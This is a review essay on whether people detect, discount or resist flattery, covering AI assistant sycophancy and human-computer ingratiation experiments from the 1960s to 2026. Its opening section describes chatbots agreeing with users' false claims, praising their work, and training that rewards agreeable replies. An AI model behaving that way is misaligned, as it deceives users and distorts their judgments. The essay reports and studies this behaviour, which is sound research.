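# Do People See Through Flattery from AI Assistants?

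## What flattery is and what seeing through it means

Flattery is praise given to please the hearer rather than because the hearer deserves it. Philosophers have written about it since Plato, and social psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1960s. The subject has become topical again because AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, praise their work and take their side more than the facts warrant.

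Seeing through flattery can mean three different things, which makes it hard to say whether users do it. A user may recognise that a reply is flattering, think less of the assistant for it, or believe and do what she would have without the flattery. Evidence that users do one of these does not show that they do the others.

### Ingratiation, flattery and deserved praise

Flattery is a form of ingratiation, which means trying to make another person like you, usually for gain. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* lists many tactics, including smiling, asking interested questions and talking about things you have in common with the other person. Research has concentrated on praise, agreement with the other person's opinions, and favours. A student who calls a professor's lecture brilliant, adopts the professor's view of a rival theory and offers to carry the professor's books is using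 all three.

Whether such conduct is ingratiation depends on the motive. In Vonk's example, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car later, but not if you are just being helpful. The two cases can look identical to an observer, and even to the person helping, since people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it.

In *Flattery*, the philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) distinguish flattery from honest compliments in much the same way. Exaggeration is the usual sign of flattery, but a true statement can flatter too. Reciting someone's degrees and awards is proper when introducing her at a public lecture but fawning at a private dinner party. A flatterer would have given the compliment whether or not it was true, so the hearer learns nothing from it, even when it is true. Eylon and Heyd compare such compliments to counterfeit money.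 The same reasoning applies to software, without any assumption about motives, because a writer whose draft is excellent learns nothing from a chatbot that calls every draft excellent.

Eylon and Heyd also hold that flattery succeeds only if the recipient believes the compliment is honest. They allow that some people detect the insincerity and feel flattered anyway, perhaps because they enjoy being thought worth flattering or sense some real admiration mixed in. But they regard such cases as parasitic on the normal kind. How unusual these people are is an important empirical question.

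### Sycophancy in AI assistants

Sycophancy, in the AI literature, is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. The word is an awkward fit because a human sycophant fawns on someone important to get something out of them. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a language model has no interests and no concept of advantage, so "complacent" would describe it better. Most researchers still use "sycophancy", but without implying a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats it as a pattern in what a model writes and assumes nothing about intent.

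*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions, none of them about motive, that together separate sycophancy from ordinary helpfulness. The user gives a cue, such as an opinion, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy or independent judgement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count.

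The behaviour takes several forms. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding. She says the invitation came too late for her to arrange leave, and the chatbot agrees, although the dates she has pasted in show four months' notice. The chatbot is agreeing with a false claim. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes such replies as matching a user's beliefs rather than the truth. If she also showed the chatbot the curt note she had sent her sister, and it called the note beautifully judged, that would be overt praise. Researchers have studied agreement with false claims the most. Ye and colleagues found it in 44 of the 70 papers they reviewed, while 12 dealt with overt praise of the user's abilities, character or work.

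The chatbot might also tell her that staying away was the right thing to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this social sycophancy, meaning affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot contradicts her. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did nothing wrong, it has disagreed with her and also told her what she hoped to hear.

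Other forms of flattery are less obvious. If she describes the quarrel as a matter of setting boundaries, the assistant might adopt that description without asking whether her sister would see it that way. Or it might list good reasons for staying away and leave out every reason for going. Such answers need not contain a false or gushing sentence. A missing argument is harder to spot than overt praise because she would have to think of it herself.

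Specialists do not fully agree on where sycophancy begins. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers rated subtle and overt forms about the same when the behaviour concerned the user's opinions. When it concerned the user as a person, they gave explicit unwarranted praise an average of 1.74 and merely deferential language 0.21. So a user who does not call a deferential reply flattering may have noticed the deference but not consider it flattery.

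The standard explanation for this behaviour is the way assistants are trained. Developers have a model write replies, score them with signals that draw partly on human ratings, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour the more agreeable reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that if replies endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than replies correcting it, even light training on those scores makes the model more sycophantic. Raters' preference for agreeable replies may be only part of the explanation, though, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found it weak and uneven across three collections of ratings.

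### Noticing, discounting and resisting

Noticing flattery means recognising that a reply is flattering or biased in one's favour. Discounting it means thinking less of the flatterer, or giving its words less weight, because of the flattery. Resisting it means making the same judgments and choices one would have made without it.

The chatbot tells the woman who skipped the wedding that putting herself first took real courage. Suppose without this reply she would have decided she had been unkind and phoned her sister at the weekend.

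She might think "it's buttering me up", enjoy it, trust the chatbot as much as before, and not phone her sister that weekend. In that case she has only noticed the flattery. Or the tone might put her off without her recognizing it as flattery. She then only discounts the chatbot: she finds it a bit lightweight and takes her next question elsewhere, but she still believes she was brave and doesn't phone. Or she might take the reply for a sincere and sensible opinion, think well of the chatbot, and still conclude, because she knows her sister, that she had been unkind. She phones on Saturday, so she has resisted the flattery without detecting it or thinking less of the chatbot.

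Suspicion can also go too far. If she decides that the chatbot is a flatterer and that she must therefore have behaved monstrously, she has noticed and discounted the flattery but not resisted it, because it has still changed her judgment, though in the opposite direction from usual. People are often poor judges of how much an influence has changed their views, so correcting for it is partly guesswork.

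Older work on persuasion makes a similar distinction. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers use what they know about sellers' goals and tactics. It treats consumers' attitudes to the product as separate from their attitudes to the marketer, so a shopper can despise a salesman and still buy the car. Eylon and Heyd distinguish two kinds of people who are not swayed by flattery: those who can tell it from an honest compliment, and those who don't care what anyone thinks of them and so can resist it without noticing it.

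### Targets and onlookers

Experiments with human flatterers suggest that onlookers, who see someone else being flattered, are more suspicious than the target, the person being flattered. Vonk's entry gives two reasons. Targets are happy to hear the praise and have little motive to examine it. Onlookers also often have an obvious clue, because the flatterer is typically a subordinate praising someone with power over them.

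A chatbot user normally has neither an onlooker nor the usual clue to a flatterer's motive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flattery often happens at meetings or parties, where bystanders can ridicule it, while a chatbot's replies usually reach the user alone, though developers may be able to read the stored conversation later. A chatbot also has no rank and can't be promoted, so the ordinary reason for suspecting a flatterer is missing.

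When Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, their participants read conversations that other people had held. These onlookers could spot flattery, but that doesn't show whether the original users did. Studies that ask readers to imagine themselves in the user's place fall somewhere in between, because the readers take the user's perspective but have no personal stake in the situation.

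### What each measurement can show

Many tests of sycophancy involve no users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the common methods and found none that explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. Tests without users can show that a model goes along with a false claim, but to find out whether it fooled anyone, researchers have to ask people questions or watch what they do.

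The most common questions are about approval, such as how good the answer was, how far people trust the assistant, and whether they would use it again. If two assistants differ only in flattery and people rate the flattering one lower, they have discounted the flattery. If they rate it higher, they have not discounted it on balance, but they may still have noticed it and either liked it or forgiven it because the rest of the answer was useful. Questions about trust are also ambiguous, because a person may trust an adviser's competence without trusting its honesty.

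To measure whether people notice flattery, researchers need to ask them specifically about bias, objectivity or flattery. Rehani and colleagues built a scale with items on whether the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", appeared eager to please and questioned the other party's assumptions, among other things. They measured trust and the quality of the information separately. Answers to such items are the most direct evidence of noticing, but asking someone whether a reply was biased invites her to look for bias, perhaps for the first time, so her answer may overstate what she noticed during the conversation. Her answer also doesn't show whether the reply influenced her.

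Only people's beliefs and choices can show whether they resist flattery. Cheng and colleagues asked people how far they felt in the right about a conflict and how willing they were to repair it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, recorded people's opinions, and their confidence in them, before and after a discussion. In a separate writing task, they compared drafts from before and after the chatbot's feedback. They argue for distinguishing what users think of an assistant from what they think or produce after using it. These measures have weaknesses. It is easier to say one is willing to apologise than to apologise. People may also change their minds because the reply contained sound information, or keep their views because those were too settled for any reply to shift.

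Resisting flattery is defined by what a person would have thought without it, which nobody can observe for a single person. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to talk to either the flattering assistant or another one. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the second group's views can be used to estimate what the first group would have thought without the flattery. If the comparison assistant argues with people, though, a gap between the groups could come from the arguing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral comparison on the grounds that affirming users and challenging them may each have effects.

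To express how large a gap is, researchers often use an effect size called d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose people who got the flattering reply rate their willingness to phone the sister at an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, people who got a neutral one average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Because d compares averages, the same 0.33 could come from a small effect on everybody or a large effect on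 a few, and d could be near zero even if the flattery won over some users and drove others the opposite way.

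## The person praised and the onlooker: human experiments since the 1960s

Edward E. Jones, an American social psychologist, ran some of the first experiments on ingratiation and published a book on it in 1964. He defined it as behaviour "illicitly designed" to affect how attractive another person finds you. By "illicitly" he meant that the ingratiator hides this purpose. Ingratiation tends to fail once the other person sees the purpose.

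This creates a problem for flatterers that later writers call the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a flatterer stands to gain from someone, the more reason he has to flatter her, and the more reason she has to doubt him. A clerk whose promotion depends on one manager has a strong and obvious motive to praise her. She would more readily believe a clerk who needs nothing from her, but he has little reason to praise her. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of company directors, describes the same problem in boardrooms, where the colleagues whose support matters most are also the hardest to win over.

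Failed flattery can also harm the flatterer. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes Jones's warning that a transparent flatterer "loses ground", because the target may respond with hostility, mistrust or avoidance. Hamilton argues that the target's power increases both the reward and the risk. For example, a manager who controls pay can help a clerk more than a colleague can, and can do more harm if she takes offence.

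Jones thought a skilled flatterer could ease the dilemma by being less obvious. He might acknowledge a weakness the target already knows she has, then praise a quality she is unsure about. Or he might disagree with her on trivial points and agree where she most wants reassurance. Hamilton expected occasional mild disagreement of this kind to fool all but the craftiest superiors.

Experiments since the 1960s have mostly found that people are less wary of flattery directed at them than onlookers are. This suggests that suspicion depends on more than knowing the flatterer's motive, because a manager praised by an employee who wants a promotion knows as well as any onlooker that the decision is hers.

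### Comparing targets with bystanders

In early experiments on ingratiation, participants judged either someone who tried to win them over or someone they watched trying to win over another person. Results from separate experiments of each kind are hard to compare because the flatterers and their words differ. *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) included both kinds of judge in the same research and varied whether the ingratiator had a reward to gain. Hamilton reports that bystanders were more sensitive to insincerity than targets were.

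By the 1990s there were enough experiments to combine. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Ingratiation, which includes flattery, had a small positive effect on how well people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator.

Godfrey, Jones and Lord had found a similar split in 1986 with pairs of students who were strangers. After each pair's first conversation, the researchers asked one student to try either to be liked or to seem highly competent at the next meeting. Students who tried to be liked seemed somewhat more likeable to their partners, but no more competent. Those who tried to seem competent did not succeed, and their partners liked them slightly less.

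Gordon also found that the size of the effect varied a good deal with the tactic, how transparent the attempt was, whether the ingratiator was addressing a superior, a subordinate or an equal, and whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker. The effect of a tactic may depend on the ingratiator's status. People expect a subordinate to agree with the boss, so agreement attracts little notice. Praise seems more natural from a superior, whose job includes judging other people's work.

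Hamilton's own experiment fits this idea. Students first read a message that made ingratiation seem either likely or unlikely. They then read conversations in which someone tried to ingratiate himself by agreeing, talking up his own merits, or flattering. The students found the conversations more coherent when they had reason to expect ingratiation, and they found flattery the least coherent of the three tactics. But Hamilton was measuring coherence, and a reader can find a remark odd without suspecting the speaker of anything.

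The difference between targets and onlookers also appears in job interviews. Candidates' efforts to make a good impression raise the ratings they get from their interviewer more than the ratings they get from someone who is only watching.

### Why onlookers become suspicious

Roos Vonk, a Dutch social psychologist, studied how onlookers react in five experiments, reported in *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998). She found that people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates as extremely dislikeable and slimy. Her third experiment showed that pleasantness towards superiors alone makes onlookers suspect an ulterior motive, and that seeing the same person treat subordinates badly confirms the suspicion.

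Onlookers in the fourth experiment wrongly came to think that the person had been nicer to superiors than to others. Vonk took this as a sign that people already have an idea of the slimy colleague and fit what they see to it. In her last experiment, people noticed the "licking upward-kicking downward" pattern without prompting, regardless of how much time they had to take in the information. This kind of suspicion therefore forms quickly and is partly a stereotype, so people who rely on it will spot many real flatterers but also suspect some people who are just polite to their boss.

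### Why targets do not

In her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk recalls that Jones called what goes on between flatterer and target the "autistic conspiracy". In the psychology of his day, "autistic" described thinking that follows wishes rather than reality. The flatterer wants a favour, the target wants to feel admired, and both come away pleased.

That account leaves open which of the target's wishes produces the effect, or whether wishes are needed at all. Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, compared three competing explanations.

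Targets might be too busy to be suspicious. Someone in a conversation has to listen, think of a reply and look interested, while an onlooker is free to wonder about the speaker's motives. If this explanation were right, onlookers given a distracting second task should become as trusting as targets. The slime experiments count somewhat against it, since onlookers there spotted the pattern even when they had little time, although they did not also have to take part in a conversation.

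Alternatively, targets might want to like the person in front of them, perhaps because they will have to keep dealing with that person. If so, an onlooker who expected to share an office with the flatterer should also be lenient, and targets should give the same benefit of the doubt to a friendly person who doesn't compliment them.

The remaining explanation is that targets want to think well of themselves. The manager can keep the clerk's compliment only if she decides that he is honest and a good judge of people, so wanting to believe it improves her opinion of him. If this is right, she should be lenient only when the praise is about her. *Too Naïve to Lead*, a 2023 paper on flattered leaders by Rogers, Sezer and Klein, cites Vonk's work for the claim that recipients rate flatterers well because they want to believe the good things they hear, and for the finding that flatterers gain credibility.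 *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a 2015 paper on simulated classmates, also treats the wish to see oneself favourably as a crucial reason why flattery works.

People also return favours whether or not they believe the praise. Rogers and colleagues point out that it is hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you, that a compliment can leave a feeling of debt, and that refusing a direct request is uncomfortable. A manager might do the clerk a favour for any of these reasons while doubting his praise. She might even say out of courtesy that she likes him more, while privately thinking less of him. Warm ratings from targets are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the targets believed the flattery.

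Self-esteem could strengthen or weaken the effect of flattery. People who think well of themselves find praise easy to believe because it matches what they already think, and Rogers and colleagues suggest that this is one reason most people do not examine a flatterer's motives. Those with low self-esteem have more need of praise but find it harder to believe. Scientific American describes experiments in which self-criticism made insincere flattery more effective and self-affirmation made it less so, which suggests that people with low self-esteem are easier to flatter, at least when quick reactions are measured. If both accounts are right, people who doubt themselves may warm to a flatterer without quite believing the praise.

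A more recent experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), measured separately whether people notice flattery and whether they enjoy it. Participants received sincere praise, flattery and control feedback from computer-generated faces and answered questions about each. They could tell praise from flattery, rating the flattery as more flattering than either the sincere praise or the control feedback, and as less reliable than the sincere praise. Flattery still made them happier than the control feedback did, and they liked the face that delivered it more. They also rated the flattery as more reliable than the control feedback.

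So these participants noticed the flattery and discounted it relative to honest praise, but they still favored the flatterer over someone who had not praised them. Eylon and Heyd treated enjoying detected flattery as the exception, but here it was the average response. The faces were artificial and the participants had nothing at stake, which may have made it easier to enjoy praise they did not believe.

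The same experiment provides a hint about who is most susceptible to flattery. Participants who scored higher on seeking praise in general showed a smaller gap between how much they liked the sincere face and how much they liked the flattering one. The correlation was −0.42, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The published statistics imply only about 30 participants, so the true correlation could be much weaker. Praise-seeking was not similarly related to the difference in how happy the two kinds of praise made people.

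### Onlookers who envy

Chan and Sengupta (2013), in *Observing flattery*, give a reason not to assume that onlookers judge flattery accurately, or to measure the error of the person praised by how far their judgment differs from an onlooker's. Earlier work had suggested that onlookers do not hold a compliment against the speaker if it seems genuine. Chan and Sengupta thought that they do, because hearing someone else praised prompts a painful comparison with oneself.

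They tested this in four experiments about a shop where a salesperson compliments another customer on her dress sense. One way they made the praise look sincere was to place it after the customer had bought something, when the salesperson no longer had a sale to win. They measured both explicit and implicit attitudes to the salesperson. An explicit attitude is the considered opinion a person states. An implicit attitude is a quick favourable or unfavourable reaction that can persist beneath that opinion, and they measured it by giving people very little time to answer.

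Onlookers' quick reactions to sincere praise were negative, even where their considered opinions were not. The business school at HKUST, a Hong Kong university, reports in its summary of the research (HKUST, 2016) that the dislike was stronger when the praised customer resembled the onlooker. This would be expected if the dislike came from envy, since people compare themselves most with those who are like them. Hazlitt's *Seeing People Praised Makes Us Envy and Hate Them* reports that 85 undergraduates at the same university took part in one of the experiments.

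Whether the praise seemed sincere affected the kind of envy onlookers felt more than whether they felt it. Seemingly sincere praise produced benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves, while seemingly insincere praise produced malicious envy, which makes them want to bring the other person down. Both kinds were frustrating, and in their quick reactions onlookers disliked the customer as well as the salesperson.

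In the last experiment, participants chose between a stylish, expensive pair of jeans and a plainer, cheaper pair. Those who had watched the flattery were more willing to buy the expensive pair, especially if some time had passed. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then hostility towards the salesperson had faded from the decision, while the wish to feel stylish had not. The onlookers discounted the flattery and thought less of the salesperson, but it still influenced their choice in her favour, even though it was directed at someone else.

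Some of the gap between targets' and onlookers' ratings may therefore come from onlookers being too harsh. Measuring how much requires a comparison speaker who does not flatter. Suppose targets rate a flatterer's likeability at 5.5 out of 7 and onlookers rate it at 4. If both groups rate the comparison speaker at 4.5, flattery has raised the targets' rating by one point and lowered the onlookers' by half a point. If both groups rate the comparison speaker at 4, flattery has raised the targets' rating by 1.5 points and left the onlookers' unchanged.

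In an Italian study, onlookers did not judge a flattering speaker harshly. For *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 university students to read a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. In one version, the candidate told students in the reader's own department that he had always valued them. In another, he said the same to philosophy students, and a control version had no compliment. The students liked the candidate best when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. Their rating of him when he praised the philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. The compliment also did not make readers more suspicious of his motives, even though he was obviously seeking votes.

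Since all of these readers were students, the philosophers may not have seemed like a separate group. Cavazza and Guidetti therefore ran a second experiment with 175 students, in which a politician addressed either university students or farmers, with or without a compliment. They excluded 41 people who could not remember whom the politician had addressed. Flattery improved the politician's rating among both the people it praised and onlookers. The researchers suggest that onlookers credit a speaker with the good qualities he sees in others, so someone who speaks kindly of farmers seems kind.

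The compliment was a single mild sentence to a whole group, so it gave onlookers little to envy and hardly looked like grovelling. Vonk's onlookers, by contrast, watched individuals and knew who had power over whom. Suspicion among onlookers seems to be more common in particular situations, above all when a subordinate is trying to win a boss's favour.

If targets were protecting their self-image, the students in the Italian experiments who identified strongly with their department should have responded most to praise of it, but they did not. However, the first experiment had only 63 participants, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, and praise of one's department is a weaker boost than praise of oneself.

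### What onlookers think of the person who rewards a flatterer

Onlookers also judge the person being flattered. Rogers and colleagues ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with a total of 4,612 participants, on what people think of a leader who is flattered and then does the flatterer a favour. Participants often concluded that the leader had naively "fallen for flattery". They thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair, and they felt less committed to the leader.

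According to Rogers and colleagues, onlookers who find flattery transparent assume that a shrewd leader would also see through it and turn the flatterer down. When a leader grants the favour, onlookers conclude that the leader did not see through the flattery. This doesn't follow, because a leader may recognise the flattery and grant the favour anyway, out of politeness or because the request was reasonable. To address this possibility, the researchers varied how aware the leader seemed to be of the flatterer's motives in their last main study.

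Opinions of the leader's warmth were more mixed. Doing a favour for a flatterer is kind, but it is unfair to everyone who did not flatter. Onlookers who did not know the leader tended to notice the kindness and thought the leader warmer. When the leader was established, onlookers gave more weight to the unfairness, and the favour no longer made the leader seem warmer.

Newcomers also made allowances in another experiment, which a researcher described in Fortune (2016). Participants played new employees. Some watched a colleague flatter a supervisor, while others watched the same conversation without the flattery. The supervisor then responded either warmly or neutrally. When the supervisor responded warmly and called the colleague a "good guy", newcomers formed a good impression whether or not they had seen any flattery. They did not take the warm response as a sign that the supervisor had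 been duped. However, a kind word is a much smaller reward than a favour, and it takes nothing away from anyone else.

### What the experiments did not test

Most of this research measures what people think of the flatterer. Less of it measures what they do afterwards, and so whether they resist the flattery. One exception is Seiter's restaurant experiment (2007), in which waitresses complimented some diners on their choice of dish and those diners left larger tips. But Seiter had told the waitresses to make the compliments genuine, and nobody asked the diners what they thought of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone saw through the praise.

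Participants in the experiments also mostly judged strangers, or people who existed only on paper, after a single exchange. A target who hears the same person praise everything she does for months might grow suspicious, or might come to depend on the praise. Research in real workplaces covers longer periods. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) summarizes findings that link ingratiation with superiors to better evaluations, higher pay and promotion, but sometimes also to being undermined by those superiors. In excess, it can stop a newcomer from settling in. Treadway, Ferris and colleagues found that supervisors who thought an employee was using a lot of ingratiation rated that employee lower on dealing with other people. But unlike participants in an experiment, these employees chose whether to ingratiate, and those who did may have differed from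 their colleagues in other ways.

The flatterers also usually did not give advice. They wanted the target to like them, and Gordon found a larger effect on liking than on performance ratings. Someone who consults an adviser needs to know whether the advice is sound, and she can like an adviser without trusting his judgement. But the smaller effect on performance ratings does not show that flattery has no effect on her decisions. If the adviser recommends what she already wanted to do, she may follow the advice without thinking him any more capable.

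Finally, the compliments came with few reasons. If a salesperson admires a customer's taste and she decides the admiration is false, she has nothing else to weigh. An adviser, however, might tell a manager that her plan is brilliant because two competitors are short of cash and a third has just lost its best engineer. She can dismiss "brilliant" as flattery and still have three facts in favour of her plan, without having heard the facts against it.

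## Praise known to be insincere: computers and salespeople, 1997 to 2010

A manager who suspects her clerk of flattering her has no proof, so she can still believe him if she wants to. In a stricter test, researchers remove that option by giving people good reason to know that the praise is empty, then check whether it affects them anyway. If it does, noticing flattery is not enough to resist it.

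Human flatterers are hard to use in studies of praise known to be insincere, because they rarely admit to flattery. Computers are easier to use, since an experimenter can tell people that a program's compliments have nothing to do with what they typed. Mass advertising also works, because a shop that praises the taste of everyone who opens its leaflet obviously doesn't know what each reader's taste is.

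### A computer that praised at random

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. As Miura and Nittono describe the game in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, the player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to help it do better. A player thinking of a zebra, for example, might have suggested asking whether the animal has stripes.

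The computer then responded to the suggestion. Fogg and Nass told some players that the praise depended on what they had typed (sincere praise) and told others that it did not (flattery). The remaining players got generic feedback.

Compared with players who got generic feedback, the flattered players were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much like the players who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that people considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, although the researchers had told them the flattering computer couldn't evaluate anything.

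These players did not have to notice the flattery themselves, because the experimenters had pointed it out, but it still influenced them. A flattered player was more likely to think she had done well than a player who got generic feedback, even though she had no more evidence that her question about stripes was a good one.

The effects of criticism make it less likely that the players had forgotten the instructions. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, summarises a version of the research in which the computer criticised some players. Those who believed they deserved the criticism felt worse about themselves and about the computer, while those who had been told it was random dismissed it. So people could take into account that the feedback was random, and they did so when it was unpleasant.

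The experiment was small, however. If the three groups were about equal, each had about 14 people, and a difference between two groups of that size is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.8. Small experiments that find significant effects tend to exaggerate them. The similar effects of flattery and sincere praise are also weak evidence that the players' knowledge made no difference, because a medium-sized difference would usually go undetected in groups this small.

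People who are told that praise is random may not fully believe it. When Miura and Nittono repeated the game, they told every participant that the computer's feedback was random. Afterwards they asked how much the participants had thought it reflected their performance. The average answer was 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and 4.7 among flattered participants. People seem to have half believed the feedback. If Fogg and Nass's players also half believed it, their response to the praise is less strange, and the test was not quite as strict as it looks.

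### Why people react to a computer's opinion

The theory behind the experiment is that people apply the habits of social life to computers without meaning to. Reeves and Nass (1996) set it out at book length in *The Media Equation*, and researchers usually call it "computers are social actors" (CASA). Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, explain that its supporters took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiment. For example, they changed "people like people who flatter them" to "people like computers that flatter them".

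One of these experiments examined whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the teaching higher on that computer than on a different one or on paper. They behaved as they would towards a teacher who asked for their opinion in person.

This finding suggests that some of the players' warmth towards the flattering computer in *Silicon sycophants* may have been courtesy rather than their real opinion. But courtesy would not explain why they also gave themselves higher marks.

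The participants in these studies did not think computers were people. Most had been to university and had plenty of experience with computers, and when the researchers explained the results, the participants insisted they would never behave that way. They did not seem to be responding to the programmer either. In experiments with more than one computer, participants assumed the same person had programmed all the computers, yet treated each one differently.

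Johnson and Gardner favour an explanation called mindlessness, in which people act on a few familiar cues without considering whether they apply. A computer produces words, responds to what the user has entered, and does jobs that people used to do. According to this account, these cues are enough to set off a social habit whatever the user believes about computers, so a player can know that the praise is random and still react as if someone had complimented her.

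Mindlessness does not explain the results for criticism, though. If players were responding without thinking, random criticism should have hurt as much as random praise pleased. Players who dismissed it must have thought about where it came from. The wish to think well of oneself, which Vonk tested with human flatterers in 2002, explains this better, because it gives people a reason to question criticism but not praise. Both explanations may be partly right. Habit could make a computer's verdict feel like a person's, while self-regard affects which verdicts people question.

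Even supporters of the theory do not claim that people treat computers and humans exactly alike. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a structured conversation by text. Those who thought they were talking to a person put much more effort into the relationship than those who thought they were talking to a computer. If social habits are weaker with computers, flattery from a computer should also affect people less, unless something else makes up for it.

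### Easy praise and experienced users

People may not ask themselves why a computer is praising them. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, found evidence of this by repeating a 1986 experiment with computers in place of the human evaluators.

Praise from a person can be insulting. If a teacher warmly congratulates a pupil for solving an easy sum, she may conclude that he thinks she is slow. If he criticises her for failing a hard one, she may conclude that he expects a lot of her. Both conclusions require her to think about what the teacher is thinking, which Mishra's participants didn't do with the computer. They took its feedback at "face value" and, as Mishra later recalled in *AI's Honey Trap*, responded well to praise even for trivial successes.

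This result limits the theory, because people did not treat the computer's feedback as they would a person's. But the difference made them easier to please. Praise for an easy task is suspicious, and these participants missed that clue, while people in the human experiment noticed it.

Not every study found the same preference for praise. In *Criticism or Praise*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) found that people who got criticism from a computer as text were more motivated, thought themselves more able, remembered more and thought the computer more intelligent. This is closer to how the pupil reasons about her teacher. So whether people take a computer's praise at face value may depend on the task or on how the computer presents its feedback.

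In a 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, which used the same animal game as Fogg and Nass, experienced computer users tended to believe that the computer "spoke the truth", felt better after flattery and rated the computer's performance more highly. Inexperienced users did not respond in this way. Most of the computer users whom the researchers asked informally expected the reverse, that experience would make people less susceptible to flattery. Miura and Nittono note that even the experienced users did not like the computer more.

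Johnson and Gardner explain this by arguing that practice makes a task automatic. A novice has to pay attention to the machine, while an expert works without much thought and so reacts to social cues without examining them. They acknowledge that there is very little other evidence that experience has this effect. Participants also came to the experiment with different amounts of experience, so the experienced and inexperienced users may have differed in other ways.

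Results were mixed for children, who had the least experience. Chiasson describes an earlier study in which children aged eight to ten who got praise from a computer liked the computer more and felt more capable than those who got neutral feedback. Her own experiments found little sign of these effects. The children enjoyed themselves whatever the computer displayed, which left little room for praise to improve their ratings.

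### Liking the computer and doubting its answers

Communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee's experiments separated how much people like a computer from whether they believe what it tells them, which questions about opinion often combine. In a 2008 experiment that Miura and Nittono describe, participants answered multiple-choice questions, and an on-screen character sometimes suggested that their answer was wrong. Flattery made participants find the computer more likeable and trustworthy, but it did not make them more willing to change their answers.

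Lee's next study, *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (2010), reports two experiments. In the second, participants again found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. A researcher who had measured only liking would have concluded that participants had not discounted the flattery.

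The suspicion disappeared when Lee gave participants a second task to do at the same time. This suggests that doubting a flatterer takes attention, and it supports an explanation also proposed for human flattery, that targets are too busy to be suspicious. Someone reading a chatbot's reply while making dinner may therefore be less likely to question its praise.

In Lee's first experiment, flattery made participants who scored low on rationality, a disposition to think things through analytically, less likely to accept the computer's suggestions. Those who scored high showed no such tendency. They may have judged the suggestions on their merits, which would be closer to resisting flattery than rejecting a suggestion because it comes from a flatterer. Such a rejection is also a mental shortcut, and it can lead people to dismiss correct suggestions.

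Miura and Nittono tested whether flattery changes what people do. In their first experiment, 72 students took a quiz in which the computer flattered them, criticised them or made no comment. It sometimes complimented participants even when they answered wrongly, for example by saying it was surprising that someone like them had got it wrong. On seven questions, the computer told participants that the other answer was probably right. Flattered participants changed their answers 1.2 times on average, compared with 2.1 times for those who got no comments. The difference was not statistically significant, but it ran against the idea that people comply in return for flattery.

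The compliments may have been excessive. Flattered participants rated the computer as less responsible and sensible than those who got no comments did. Some said the feedback was hard to believe or made them angry, and the researchers suspect they took it as sarcasm.

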